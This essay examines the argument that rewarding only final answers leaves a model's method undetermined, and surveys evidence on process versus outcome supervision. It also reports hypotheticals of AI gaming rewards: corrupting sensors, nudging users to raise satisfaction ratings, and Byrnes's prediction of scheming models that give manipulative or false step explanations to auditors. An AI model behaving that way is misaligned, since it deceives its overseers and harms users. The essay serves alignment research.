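# Outcome rewards do not fix the method: the underdetermination argument for process supervision

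## The argument and the terms it uses

Process supervision trains an AI model using judgments of each step of its work, made by people or by another model standing in for them. Outcome supervision uses only the final result. One argument for process supervision starts from the fact that many methods can produce a correct result, so rewarding only the result does not determine the method. This is an example of underdetermination, which means that the evidence fits several explanations equally well or, in this case, that the reward fits several methods equally well.

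*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) includes an example in which a DeepMind language model reached a correct answer through faulty reasoning. In the problem, Tyrion changes his face mask twice each time he goes out, and he goes out three times a day. The task is to find how many masks he uses in two days. The model worked out six masks a day, wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied six by two and correctly answered 12. Its reward had depended only on whether final answers were correct, so nothing in the reward had discouraged the nonsensical sentence about days. The researchers call the example "lemon-picked" because they chose it for its badness, so it shows that such errors happen but not how often.

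### Policy, trace and reward

A policy is a rule for choosing the next step in a given situation. When a language model solves a word problem, the situation is the problem plus whatever the model has written so far, and the next step is the next line. The trace is the full sequence of lines the model writes for one problem, including the final answer. The reward is a number that the training procedure assigns to an attempt. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to make high-reward attempts more likely.

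The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) puts the two kinds of reward into formulas. For a problem $x$, reasoning steps $z_1, \dots, z_T$ and a final answer $y$,

$$R_{\text{out}}(x, y) = 1 \text{ if } y \text{ is correct, and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

$$R_{\text{proc}} = r_1 + r_2 + \dots + r_T$$

where $r_t$ is the score of step $z_t$, given the problem and the steps before it. The steps do not appear in the outcome formula at all, and the whole argument grows out of that absence.

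Outcome rewards are common practice. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the report on a reasoning model from the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek, describes rewarding reasoning tasks with one rule that checks the boxed answer and another that checks the format, without a learned scorer. *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025), from the same laboratory, calls rewarding final answers the conventional approach in mathematics, but lists as a limitation that a model can reach the right answer through flawed logic or lucky errors.

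When no simple rule can judge the output, developers train a second model to score it. An outcome reward model learns from labels on final answers, and a process reward model learns from labels on steps. Uesato and colleagues gave every line of a trace the same outcome label, based on its final answer, so the three lines of the face-mask trace (six masks a day, the sentence about days, the answer) would be labeled correct, correct, correct. For the process labels, human annotators mark the first major mistake, and every line from there on counts as wrong, so the same three lines are labeled correct, incorrect, incorrect.

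Papers differ somewhat on what counts as outcome supervision. *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?* (2025) includes any feedback that comes only after the final output, even if it grades the quality of the whole written reasoning. The proof-writing model of Shao and colleagues gets a single score of 0, 0.5 or 1 for a finished proof, but that score still depends on the steps. The underdetermination argument depends on what the judge looks at and hardly at all on when the score arrives, so the useful definition of outcome supervision is the narrow one, a judgment of the final result alone.

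### The four premises

The argument runs as follows.

1. Many policies earn the same outcome reward.
2. The designers would reject some of these policies if they saw how they worked.
3. Which of them training produces depends on inductive bias and reachability, not on what the designers meant.
4. Rewarding steps narrows the set towards methods that people endorse.

The conclusion is that designers should prefer process supervision where the method matters. Inductive bias is whatever in the model, the data or the training algorithm favours one solution over others that score the same. Reachability is whether training, starting from a given model, ever samples a method and so can reinforce it.

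Premise 1 is easy to support for single traces. *AudioRSI* (2026), a paper on models that reason about sound, observes that careful acoustic analysis earns the same reward as a lucky guess. How often this happens depends heavily on the task. In *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected 237 solutions to 79 hard physics questions from GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Of these, 83 had a wrong answer, 130 had a right answer and clean reasoning, and 24 (about 16% of the right answers) had a right answer but an error in the reasoning. The 16% figure is uncertain because any false claim counted as an error, whether or not the conclusion depended on it, and the lead author had to settle the label himself in 16 of the 24 cases.

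*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) found that correct answers reached through invalid reasoning were extremely rare on MATH-500, a set of competition-style mathematics problems, but frequent when models had to say which of two responses was better and explain why. According to the paper, invalid reasoning seldom arrives at the right solution to a mathematics problem because so many solutions are possible, whereas a guess between two responses is right half the time. Outcome rewards should therefore score valid and invalid reasoning equally most often where the final result carries little information, which is a reason not to apply rates from one domain to another.

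Premise 1 is about policies rather than individual traces. Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, give the example of a solver who reduces 16/64 by crossing out the two sixes and gets 1/4, which is correct and earns full reward. The same trick turns 26/64 into 2/4, which is wrong, so a policy of crossing out digits would soon score worse than a policy of dividing properly. To tie with the good policy, an unwanted one has to earn the same reward over the whole set of training problems. A policy that words a line wrongly without affecting the arithmetic, as in the example about days, can do this, and so can one that recalls answers from memory. Many other bad methods can't, so the premise is weaker than a list of odd traces makes it look.

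Premise 2 is a claim about what designers want, and in some settings it is false or nearly so. If anyone can easily check the answer and nobody will read the working, there is little reason to object to an ugly method. But a student using a tutoring program needs the steps, so the conclusion is limited to cases "where the method matters".

The best-documented case for premise 3 comes from ordinary supervised learning, where a model learns to predict labels from examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, compare the situation to a system of equations with more unknowns than independent equations. For example, a + b = 12 has the solutions (6, 6) and (5, 7), and nothing in the equation favours either. Likewise, a training procedure that responds only to the score will return an arbitrary one of the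 top-scoring models. The researchers tested this by training the same model several times, changing only incidental choices such as the random seed. The resulting models scored alike on held-out data from the training distribution but behaved differently on tests designed to probe them outside it. Their cases were medical images, health records and text classification, so they support the premise by analogy for reasoning models trained by reinforcement.

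Reachability has no close counterpart there because it comes from how reinforcement learning works. When Uesato and colleagues trained on final answers, starting from a model that had seen only a handful of worked examples, the model wrote 96 full traces per problem and then trained on every trace that reached the right answer. An excellent method got no reinforcement if it appeared in none of the 96. Traces that reached the right answer despite a nonsensical line were treated the same as clean ones.

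The core of Premise 4 is that the traces with full marks for process are a subset of the traces with the right answer. This holds if the judges score every step, including the last one, which states the answer, because a trace that passes every step also passes the last. The face-mask trace gets the right answer but not full marks for process. How much this shows depends on whether the judges are right and on what "method" means.

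### Ties and misspecified rewards

Misspecification is a second problem with outcome rewards, and it is easy to confuse with underdetermination. A reward is misspecified when an unwanted method earns more than the intended one. The table gives invented average rewards for one example of each problem.

| Condition | Intended method | Unwanted method | Pressure from the outcome reward |
|---|---|---|---|
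| Underdetermination | 0.90 | 0.90 | None either way |
| Misspecification | 0.70 | 0.85 | Towards the unwanted method |

An example of the underdetermined case is two mathematics solvers that both get 90% of answers right, one with sound working and the other with careless working. A hypothetical from Uesato and colleagues illustrates the misspecified case. An assistant is rewarded for the satisfaction that users report, and it raises its score by nudging users towards preferences that are easier to satisfy.

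The two cases call for different remedies. In a tie, any small extra push towards the intended method is enough, and it doesn't reduce reward. Under misspecification, the intended method earns 0.15 less reward on every attempt, and more training on the same reward makes the problem worse. The outcome reward does determine the method in that case, but it favours the wrong one, so the underdetermination argument doesn't apply. Someone who wants process supervision as the cure for manipulation needs to argue instead that the reward is wrong.

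D'Amour and colleagues make the same distinction for supervised learning, between underspecified pipelines and what they call structural failure modes. Their structural cases include a skin-cancer classifier that relied on the surgical ink doctors had drawn around suspicious lesions. The ink may have carried information that the rest of the photograph lacked, so a classifier that ignored it could not have scored as well. The distinction also suggests a check, which is to retrain the model with different seeds. If the reward favours the bad method, the runs should share the defect, whereas if good and bad methods earn equal reward, the runs can differ. The check isn't conclusive, since a strong inductive bias could lead every run to the same method even when the rewards are equal.

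Much of the literature doesn't distinguish between a shortcut that earns the same reward as the intended method and one that earns more. Mang and colleagues write that outcome training rewards a shortcut "equally", which describes a tie, but they classify the phenomenon as reward hacking, which usually means earning more by the unwanted route. Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, the OpenAI study that made process supervision widely known, say in one sentence that outcome supervision conveys less precise preferences, and in the next that models could learn to exploit the reward signal. Imprecise preferences are compatible with a tie, but exploitation implies that the shortcut earns more. Uesato and colleagues do better, if only because they make the two points in different passages. They warn in one that outcome training may find strategies that people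 struggle to understand when those are the easiest, and in another of manipulation that raises ratings.

### Where the argument came from

Some of the blurring comes from earlier work. In December 2014 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposed "approval-directed" agents. Such an agent estimates how highly a human overseer would rate each available action after thinking about it at length, and takes the action with the highest estimate. Christiano contrasted these with agents that pursue a goal. One of his main worries was misspecification, in which designers give a powerful agent a slightly wrong goal and cannot correct it later. The idea of judging an action without waiting for its consequences carried over to process supervision.

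Ought, a research organisation then building the AI research assistant Elicit, turned this into a programme in April 2022 with Stuhlmüller and Byun's post *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes*. The post places machine-learning systems on a spectrum from those built out of tasks people can understand, with direct supervision of the reasoning steps, to those optimised end to end on final results. Stuhlmüller and Byun claim almost no novelty and credit Christiano and Jonathan Uesato. Their case for safety is mostly about systems gaming their evaluations, though their remark that proxy objectives don't fully separate "things seem good" from "things are good" points to a tie.

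The paper by Uesato and colleagues followed in November 2022. They note that Ought's post and informal discussion had already distinguished process from outcome, but they believed theirs was the first empirical paper on the distinction. They also supplied the measure that the underdetermination argument needed, trace error, which is the share of solutions with a correct final answer that contain at least one wrong step. It captures errors of method that final-answer accuracy misses. None of these three texts sets out the four premises as a chain. The chain is a reconstruction, separated here from the misspecification argument to show how much it supports on its own.

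### What "method" can mean

The word "method" covers the written steps, the hidden computation inside the network, and the model's disposition in new situations. In the face-mask case, the written steps contain a false sentence about days, but the computation may have been fine, since the network multiplied by the right number and could have taken the 2 straight from the question. The disposition is what the same model would do with a problem about weeks, or with one where confusing the units changes the answer, and a single trace is weak evidence of that.

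Mang and colleagues have evidence that a model's written steps can differ from its hidden computation. They made a small model trained on outcome rewards answer problems without writing any reasoning. The correct answer was among its 64 most likely answers for 33% to 73% of problems, depending on the test. On one of those tests, AIME 2024, answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 64 uniform guesses would succeed about 6% of the time. The correct answer was among the model's top 64 for 83% of problems where its written solution had stated the right result without deriving it, compared with 63% of problems where the solution was flawed in other ways. They think memorised answers probably contributed. The experiment shows that the model had another way to reach the answer, but not that it used this method when it wrote the flawed solution.

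Premise 4 is most plausible for the written steps, because the judges read them, the reward depends on them, and the subset reasoning applies to them directly. Extending it to hidden computation requires the further assumption that a network that writes approved steps also follows those steps internally. Uesato and colleagues caution that written reasoning need not represent the internal process, and critics of process supervision use this point to reply to the argument.

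Step labels face a different difficulty with disposition because, like answer labels, they cover only the problems that came up in training. Two policies could produce identical traces on all of those problems, with every line approved, and still behave differently on a new kind of problem.

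## The case for supervising steps

The first arguments for process supervision concerned AI systems far more capable than a solver of word problems. Ought imagined a future in which automated systems make most decisions, and its safety argument starts from the difficulty of telling such systems what people want. Nobody knows how to write down an objective like avoiding every side effect that people would dislike if they understood it. Designers therefore use measurable proxies, such as business returns or user ratings, and training pushes the system towards whatever raises the proxy. A weak system does this mostly by doing its job. On this view, a capable enough system will eventually find it easier to compromise the sensors or corrupt the institutions that produce the measurements.

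If good results are no longer a reason to trust a system, Ought argues that an understanding of its parts can be. Engineers expected the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its modules and its deployment plan, even though nobody had watched a similar telescope unfold in space. Ought wanted to build AI systems in the same way. To find out whether iron supplements would help them, someone could clarify the question, search for papers, check each study for relevance and risk of bias, discard those that fail and summarise the rest. A process-based system has a component for each of these steps, and people train it by demonstrating the step or judging how well the component did it. Training never selects a component for its effect on a final score, so it doesn't reward gaming that score.

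Ought calls this "safety by construction", but claims only that designers who understand each part "may be able to avoid" the failure. Neural networks always remain outcome-based to some extent, because training gives each layer whatever weights make the whole network work. Ought also concedes in the post that end-to-end training can almost always do better on any single metric.

Most of this argument is about misspecification, since corrupting a sensor earns more reward than honest work, but one example in the post is about underdetermination. MuZero, a program that mastered Go, chess and shogi without human games or hard-coded rules, contains a network that appears to model the game, taking a position and a move and producing the next position. Training adjusts all of MuZero's networks together to earn reward, so this one need not represent anything a person would recognise as a position.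 Any internal code that led to equally good moves would earn as much. A commenter on the post concluded that training on the outcome alone, with no insight into the process, risks a system that misbehaves outside the situations it trained on.

A year later, OpenAI supported process supervision in *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the study by Lightman and colleagues. The announcement presents process supervision as a way to train a model directly to produce a chain of thought (the written reasoning before an answer) that people endorse, and warns that outcome supervision "may reward an unaligned process". This can happen even if the model isn't trying to fool the sensors, because an unaligned process that produces the same outcomes as an aligned one gets the same reward.

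### Premise 1 in symbols

Write a trace as $\tau = (z, y)$, where $z$ stands for all the reasoning steps and $y$ for the final answer. Suppose that the reward on problem $x$ depends only on the answer, so that $R(x, \tau) = g(x, y)$ for some function $g$. Now sort the traces into classes, with two traces in the same class if they end in the same answer. The reward is constant on each class:

$$y = y' \;\Rightarrow\; R(x, (z, y)) = R(x, (z', y'))$$

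The face-mask trace and a flawless solution to the same problem both end in 12, so they receive the same outcome reward.

The premise is about policies, which means averaging over all the traces that a policy might write. If $\pi(z, y \mid x)$ is the probability that policy $\pi$ writes steps $z$ and then answer $y$, its average reward on the problem is

$$J_x(\pi) = \sum_{y} \sum_{z} \pi(z, y \mid x)\, g(x, y) = \sum_{y} \pi(y \mid x)\, g(x, y)$$

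where $\pi(y \mid x)$ is the total probability of giving answer $y$ by any route. The steps have dropped out. Two policies that give each answer equally often on every training problem earn exactly the same, even if one of them reasons soundly and the other never does. Whether training can actually produce such a pair is an empirical matter.

The case for supervising steps also depends on what counts as a wrong step. *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) formally defines incorrect steps so that any solution containing one has an incorrect final answer. A step is correct if at least one correct solution contains it. On this definition, trace error is zero for every model, and "there are 2 days in a day" is a correct step because the solution containing it reached the correct answer, 12. The definition makes it easier to derive step scores from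 final answers, but it assumes that a solution with a wrong step can't reach the correct answer, which is the point in dispute.

Premise 1 is interesting only if judges can fault a step while accepting the answer. The instructions Uesato and colleagues gave their annotators partly allow this. They defined a major mistake as a step that either states something incorrect or has to be undone before the correct solution is possible. The sentence about days states something incorrect but does not have to be undone.

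### The first test, on grade-school problems

Uesato and colleagues ran their comparison on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems with whole-number answers. All of their models came from the same 70-billion-parameter language model. The model behind the face-mask example was at the outcome end of the range, and it had seen only five worked examples before it was trained on final answers. The model at the process end learned to imitate full solutions that people had written for about 7,100 problems. Each model wrote 96 solutions to every test problem and submitted a random one of those that reached the most common final answer. People then checked the working in 200 submitted solutions with correct answers from each model, with two raters per solution.

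| | Trained on final answers | Trained to imitate written solutions |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong final answers | 23.5% | 22.3% |
| Trace error, average of the two raters | 19.8% | 11.4% |
| Trace error, counting only errors both raters marked | 7.9% | 4.8% |
| Trace error, counting errors either rater marked | 31.7% | 18.0% |

The two models' final answers were almost equally accurate, but the model trained on answers reached its correct ones through flawed working about 1.7 times as often. The first row alone gives little reason to prefer either model.

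The last two rows show how far the raters disagreed. They gave the same overall verdict on 87% of solutions, but since most solutions had no error, much of that agreement would have arisen by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and runs from 0 (chance) to 1 (perfect agreement), was only 0.34. For the outcome-trained model, when at least one rater found a mistake in a solution, the other had passed it about three-quarters of the time. The researchers' explanation is that a solution with a wrong answer usually contains a clear-cut mistake, whereas errors behind a right answer are subtler.

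So we can't tell from the study whether the true rate for the outcome-trained model was nearer to one in thirteen or one in three. There is stronger evidence that this model does worse, because it does so under every way of counting and by a similar ratio. But the strict count is roughly 16 flawed solutions against 10, and chance could easily produce that gap. Premise 1 requires only that a reward for answers lets some flawed working through, and the 16 solutions that both raters faulted are enough to establish that.

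The whole difference can't be attributed to the outcome reward, because the models had different starting points and final-answer training on top of the imitation model raised trace error only from 11.4% to 12.1%, which was not statistically significant. Outcome labels also helped improve the working. When a learned scorer chose which of the imitation model's solutions to submit, trace error fell to 3.5% with a process reward model and to 4.4% with an outcome reward model, which had come to track whether steps were correct.

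### GPT-4 and the 800,000 labels

Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on MATH, a much harder set of problems, with models built on GPT-4. Their human labellers marked steps as positive, negative or neutral and stopped at the first negative one. The resulting dataset, PRM800K, has about 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions. A process reward model learned to predict these labels, and its score for a whole solution was the probability that every step is correct, computed as a product:

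$$s(\tau) = p_1 \times p_2 \times \dots \times p_T$$

Ten steps at 0.99 each give a score of 0.90. If one of them drops to 0.30, the score drops to 0.27, so a single doubtful step is enough to give a long solution a low score.

The researchers used these scores only to choose among finished solutions, not to train the model that wrote them. That model wrote 1,860 solutions per problem, and the reward model picked the one to submit. On 500 problems kept out of training, the process reward model's choice had the right final answer 78.2% of the time, compared with 72.4% for the outcome reward model and 69.6% for taking the most common answer. The process reward model also did better than the outcome reward model on recent physics, chemistry, calculus and competition exams, at 72.9% to 63.8%.

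The result suggested that safer training need not reduce performance. Researchers call the performance lost by using a safety method its alignment tax, and OpenAI said that process supervision has a negative alignment tax, meaning that it improves performance, at least in mathematics. That would answer Ought's worry that end-to-end training performs better on any single metric, but only for one domain and one way of using the scores.

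The headline numbers are weaker evidence about underdetermination than they look. When a solution is correct throughout, step labels and outcome labels contain the same information. Step labels add the most when the answer is wrong, because they locate the first mistake, and only 14% of the solutions in the full PRM800K collection ended in a right answer. Lightman and colleagues attribute the advantage to easier credit assignment, which means working out which step caused a failure. But an outcome reward already distinguishes wrong answers from right ones, and the underdetermination argument is about solutions with right answers, which all receive the same outcome reward. Lightman and colleagues also graded the chosen solutions on their final answers and did not report a rate of trace error.

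A smaller experiment in the same paper comes closer. The researchers used the large process reward model in place of human labellers and trained three small reward models on identical solutions. The first learned from step labels. The second learned from a single verdict per solution, which was positive only if the large model approved every step. The third learned from a check of the final answer. When each model picked the best of 500 solutions, the first did best and the third did worst. The step labels beat the single verdict because they showed where the errors were. According to the researchers, the single verdict beat the answer check because the answer check rewards solutions that reach the right answer through incorrect reasoning. Rewarding those solutions made the third model worse even at picking correct answers.

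Others have since found a similar advantage in answer accuracy outside mathematics. *ToolComp* (Nath, Raja and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models on 485 tasks that require a language model to chain together tools such as web search and Python. Process reward models beat outcome reward models at picking a correct attempt, by 19% when a base model wrote the attempts and by 11% when a fine-tuned model did.

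The labels have changed more than the method. Human labels are expensive, and *LeanPRM* (2026) describes how later projects derived step labels from outcomes. They let a model continue from a given step many times and score the step by how often the continuations reach the right answer. A nonsensical but harmless step scores well because the continuations still reach the right answer, so these labels partly bring back the problem that step labels were meant to solve. *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. *Unmasking Reasoning Processes* (2026) uses step labels from Gemini 3 Pro, which was given the correct final answer.

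Premise 4 holds for hard problems only if the labels, whatever their source, are reliable on those problems. According to *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), a 2024 evaluation found that existing process reward models mostly failed to generalise to problems harder than those in GSM8K and MATH.

### Flawed reasoning in newer models

GPT-4 and the 70-billion-parameter model are now old, but newer models also seem to make this kind of mistake. *FAPO* (Ding, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested three openly available models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3-1.7B, on a large set of mathematics problems. Another model, Qwen3-32B, checked the attempts that had reached the right answer and found invalid steps in 20% to 40% of them. *FAPO* also cites earlier benchmark studies in which the share was as high as 50% in some cases.

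They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B by reinforcement on final answers. The model got steadily more answers right, but about 30% of its correct attempts remained flawed throughout. We would expect this if sound and flawed attempts earned the same reward, since the model would have no reason to change the proportion. But the proportion might also have held steady because the model began to solve harder problems as it improved. The researchers found that flawed reasoning is most common on problems a model rarely solves, so flawed attempts at those could have offset cleaner work on the easy ones. This link with difficulty may also explain why the 2026 study of reward modelling from natural language feedback found almost no invalid reasoning behind right answers on MATH-500, whose problems are no longer hard for good models.

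These rates depend on the judge's accuracy. On a test set of right-answer solutions with known labels, 85% of the flaws that Qwen3-32B reported were real, and it found 91% of the real ones. For the smaller Qwen3-4B the figures were 69% and 98%, and Ding and colleagues noticed that judges like it flag trivia such as unsimplified fractions. If those figures carried over to new problems, a true rate of 30% would be measured as 32% with the larger judge and 42% with the smaller one. The reported rates may also be too low in some cases. Qwen3-32B had the correct answer and the human raters on GSM8K had a reference solution, so either might have judged a doubtful step leniently because the solution reached the right answer.

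Ding and colleagues also tested a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, after outcome training. They checked by hand 20 solutions with right answers from each of three tests: the 2024 and 2025 editions of AIME, an American mathematics competition, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. The table lists these counts with the other measurements, including the one for physics by Yeadon and colleagues.

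| Study | Models | Problems | Right answers with flawed working |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uesato and colleagues | 70B model trained on final answers | GSM8K | 8% to 32% of 200, depending on the raters |
| Ding and colleagues | Three open models | Mathematics | 20% to 40% of correct attempts |
| Ding and colleagues | Qwen2.5-32B trained on final answers | AIME 2024 | 4 of 20 |
| Ding and colleagues | The same | AIME 2025 | 1 of 20 |
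| Ding and colleagues | The same | GPQA-Diamond | 10 of 20 |
| Yeadon and colleagues | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Hard physics questions | 24 of 154 |

With samples of only 20, a result of 4 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 6% to 44%. The contrast between the competition problems and the multiple-choice questions is more reliable, because the same pattern appeared when Qwen3-32B judged this model (15.5% and 10.9% on the two AIME tests against 45.7% on GPQA-Diamond). The contrast also makes sense, since guesses succeed far more often on multiple-choice questions.

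Only the last row covers models near the frontier of 2026, and it is about physics. It suggests that the problem persists in very capable systems, but not that it is equally common in their mathematics. Proofs can't provide the missing evidence about mathematics, because a proof has no answer that can be graded separately from the working.

### How equal reward works in training, and what a penalty changes

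Ding and colleagues trained with GRPO, an algorithm that compares several attempts at the same problem. It calculates a weight for each attempt by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. Training makes attempts with positive weights more likely and attempts with negative weights less likely. Suppose a model makes eight attempts. Four are right and earn +1, and four are wrong and earn −1. The average is 0 and the standard deviation is 1, so every right attempt gets a weight of +1. If one of the right attempts was a lucky guess, training reinforces it just as much as the other three.

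They trained a small detector model to find the first wrong step, and subtracted 1 from the reward for right answers with flawed working. In the example, the lucky guess now gets a reward of 0, its weight drops to +0.13, and the weight of each of the three sound attempts rises to +1.21. Training still encourages the guess a little, which the researchers intended because flawed attempts help a weak model make its first progress. Once sound attempts outnumber wrong ones, the guess's weight becomes negative. With five sound attempts, one guess and two wrong answers, it is −0.44.

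With the penalty, Qwen2.5-32B's answer accuracy rose from 38.9% to 42.4% on AIME 2024 and from 29.5% to 33.5% on AIME 2025. The share of right answers with flawed working fell from 15.5% to 7.1% on AIME 2024 and from 10.9% to 1.7% on AIME 2025, but only from 45.7% to 42.0% on GPQA-Diamond. Qwen3-32B both supplied the labels for training the detector and judged the result, so some of this drop could come from learning what Qwen3-32B tends to accept. The hand check also found fewer flawed solutions on the three benchmarks, with 2, 0 and 7 out of 20, down from 4, 1 and 10.

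This is some of the more direct support for premise 4, at least for written steps, because a reward based on the working shifted the model towards working that people accept. The details of the reward mattered a great deal. When the reward was the proportion of correct steps before the first error, the model learned to write only the steps it was sure of and skip the rest.

### What the wrong steps look like

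Uesato and colleagues printed five randomly selected solutions in which their outcome-trained model got the right answer but a rater had marked a step as wrong. In one, a boat takes on 2 litres of water for every 10 feet rowed. The model gives the rate as 0.2 litres per second instead of per foot, calculates that 80 feet makes 1.6 litres, and then gives the correct answer of 16. In another, a baker wants to sell 120 crates of bread and sells 65. The model adds up the sales as 55, subtracts this from 120 to get 65, mistakes that figure for the sales, and subtracts again to get the correct shortfall of 55. A solution about a classroom repeats itself for many lines, some of them false, before it reaches the right total. The other two are barely errors. One has stray decimals in a calculation. A rater marked the other down for a blank line, but the researchers would have passed it.

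These mistakes would harm a student who relied on the working, but they are not strategies for earning reward, because a model that routinely mixed up its units or sums would get most answers wrong. The guessing and skipped reasoning that Ding and colleagues describe are closer to such strategies, since a model can use them on every problem it can't solve and sometimes earn reward. So premise 1 holds for written steps in mathematics, where outcome-based training regularly rewards working that a careful reader would reject. But nothing in these traces resembles the corrupted sensors and institutions that Ought was worried about.

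Mathematics may be the wrong place to look for dangerous steps. Uesato and colleagues expect process and outcome feedback to agree more closely in mathematics than in domains where bad behaviour can raise the reward, as with their hypothetical assistant that nudges its users. A low rate of dangerous steps in mathematics is therefore little evidence that such an assistant would be safe, although the problem with the assistant would be a misspecified reward.

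## The reply that every step is itself an outcome

A judge who checks every line of a solution still sees only what the model wrote. The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2023) bases an objection on this in *Thoughts on “Process-Based Supervision” / MONA*. Some unseen computation produces each written step, so judging the step means judging that computation's outcome. If outcome rewards don't determine the model's method, step rewards shouldn't determine how it produces each step.

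### The lidar example

Byrnes imagines asking an AI system to work out how to make cheaper lidar, the laser sensor that some cars use to measure distance. The system thinks for a while and prints step 1, which is to list the technical approaches to lidar and the parts each one needs. It thinks again and prints step 1.1, which is to search every paper and patent on the subject and group them by approach. After more thinking, it prints step 1.1.1, and so on. Occasionally, people pick a printout at random, judge how much they like it compared with other possible printouts, and train the system on that judgment.

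The attraction, as Byrnes first understood it from Ought's post, is that people can read what the system is doing. If the system prints that it will list the technical approaches, it presumably spends its next stretch of thinking listing them, but nothing in the training ensures this. The auditors see step 1.1 but not the thinking before it, just as someone who grades only answers sees 12 but not the working. Byrnes calls the label "process-based" "almost a shell game" and says that it confuses the plan to audit printouts and train on the verdicts with the hope that the printouts describe the only process that matters.

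We can write this in the same way as the argument about final answers. Let $s$ be the problem together with the steps so far, $h$ the hidden computation, $z$ the next step and $r(s, z)$ the judge's score for that step. If policy $\pi$ goes through computation $h$ and then writes $z$ with probability $\pi(h, z \mid s)$, its average reward for the step is

$$J_s(\pi) = \sum_{z} \sum_{h} \pi(h, z \mid s)\, r(s, z) = \sum_{z} \pi(z \mid s)\, r(s, z)$$

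The average process reward does not depend on the hidden computation, just as the average outcome reward does not depend on the written steps. If two policies are equally likely to write each step in every training situation, they earn the same average process reward, however differently they compute the steps.

One of the training methods that Uesato and colleagues tested treated each step as an episode of its own. The model proposed 96 candidates for the next line, a process reward model scored them, and the highest-scoring candidate became the next line. Within each episode, the line is the final result, so its score is an outcome reward.

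Designers could ask the system to write out its thinking between steps 1 and 1.1 and judge that too, but some further computation would then produce those extra sentences. Designers could keep subdividing until they reached the individual layers of the network, which Ought concedes remain outcome-based.

The objection applies directly to how advocates describe the method. OpenAI said that process supervision rewards a model for "following an aligned chain-of-thought", but the reward depends only on the model writing one. The objection applies less to the proposal Byrnes was responding to, by the grantmaker and writer Holden Karnofsky. Karnofsky's version lets a system brainstorm invisibly for five hours before it proposes an email, provided it can't act on the outside world in the meantime. Byrnes came to accept that this version solves a narrower problem, but it does so without anyone claiming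 to know how the system thinks. In 2025 he added the method's newer name, MONA (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval), to his title.

### What a judgment of a step leaves open

Judging a step doesn't establish which hidden computation produced it. Uesato and colleagues concede this, writing that reasoning traces "do not necessarily represent the model's internal reasoning process". They say most of the reasoning happens in the network's activations, and the caution applies especially where a model might deceive. They make an exception for strictly modular systems, in which separate networks handle separate steps and pass only text between them. In these systems the text does carry the reasoning from one network to the next, although each network still has its own hidden computation.

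It is also unclear whether the judge is rewarding correct steps or steps that look correct. In one of Byrnes's examples, the lidar system reports that it is unsure how to calculate the legal intensity limit for certain laser pulses, and proposes to buy the American laser safety standard for $225. The purchase is sensible if the system is unsure and wasteful if it already knows the answer. Auditors can ask whether they would be unsure themselves, but they can't tell from the printout whether the system is, because an honest system and a dishonest one could print the same words and earn the same reward.

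That case is a tie, but a false step that looks better than a true one earns more reward, which makes the step reward misspecified. Byrnes expects training on audits to make the system's explanations more elaborate, then subtly manipulative, and eventually false where auditors can't check them. Uesato and colleagues add that a person marking a step may be relying on an evaluation of where the step led, in which case the label is effectively an outcome label.

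Finally, approving each step doesn't determine how the model will behave outside training. Byrnes argues that a capable system will learn to predict the long-term consequences of its proposals, because auditors care about those consequences and predicting them helps it predict the verdict. The system may also come to want certain consequences, and the audits will reinforce that desire as long as it leads to proposals that auditors like. In a situation unlike any in training, the same desire could lead to proposals that auditors would reject, and a correction after the first harmful step might come too late. Similarly, a system penalised for a dangerous plan might learn to dislike such plans or only to dislike getting caught.

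Byrnes generalised the argument in July 2025 in *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming*. He calls a reward "behaviorist" if it depends on what a system does and not on what it is thinking, and he says this covers almost every reward function in the reinforcement learning and language model literature. A reward for printed steps is also behaviorist in this sense. He predicts that such rewards will eventually produce AI that pretends to be cooperative while looking for opportunities to do serious harm. The prediction is mainly about AI that works like a human brain, and he extends it to language models only if their competence comes overwhelmingly from reinforcement learning.

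Redwood Research's *The behavioral selection model* (December 2025) describes the mechanism without predicting disaster from it. Training strengthens patterns inside a network according to the behaviour they cause. If grabbing nearby trash earns reward, training strengthens the circuits that lead to grabbing it. By the same reasoning, rewarding an approved line strengthens whichever circuits produced it, including any that a designer would reject.

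### Underdetermination in philosophy

Philosophers have long studied a similar problem about scientific theories and evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* traces it to Pierre Duhem, a French physicist and philosopher of science working around 1900, and distinguishes two difficulties in his work. One is that physicists derive a prediction from a group of assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that at least one assumption is wrong but not which. Similarly, a wrong final answer shows that a chain of steps contains a mistake but not where, and step labels help by locating it.

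Duhem's other difficulty, about successful predictions, is the one that matters here. The physicist Foucault showed experimentally that light travels faster in air than in water, as the wave theory predicted and the particle theory did not. Duhem pointed out that refuting the particle theory would not prove the wave theory, because light might be something nobody had yet imagined. Similarly, neither a correct answer nor an approved step rules out every unintended method.

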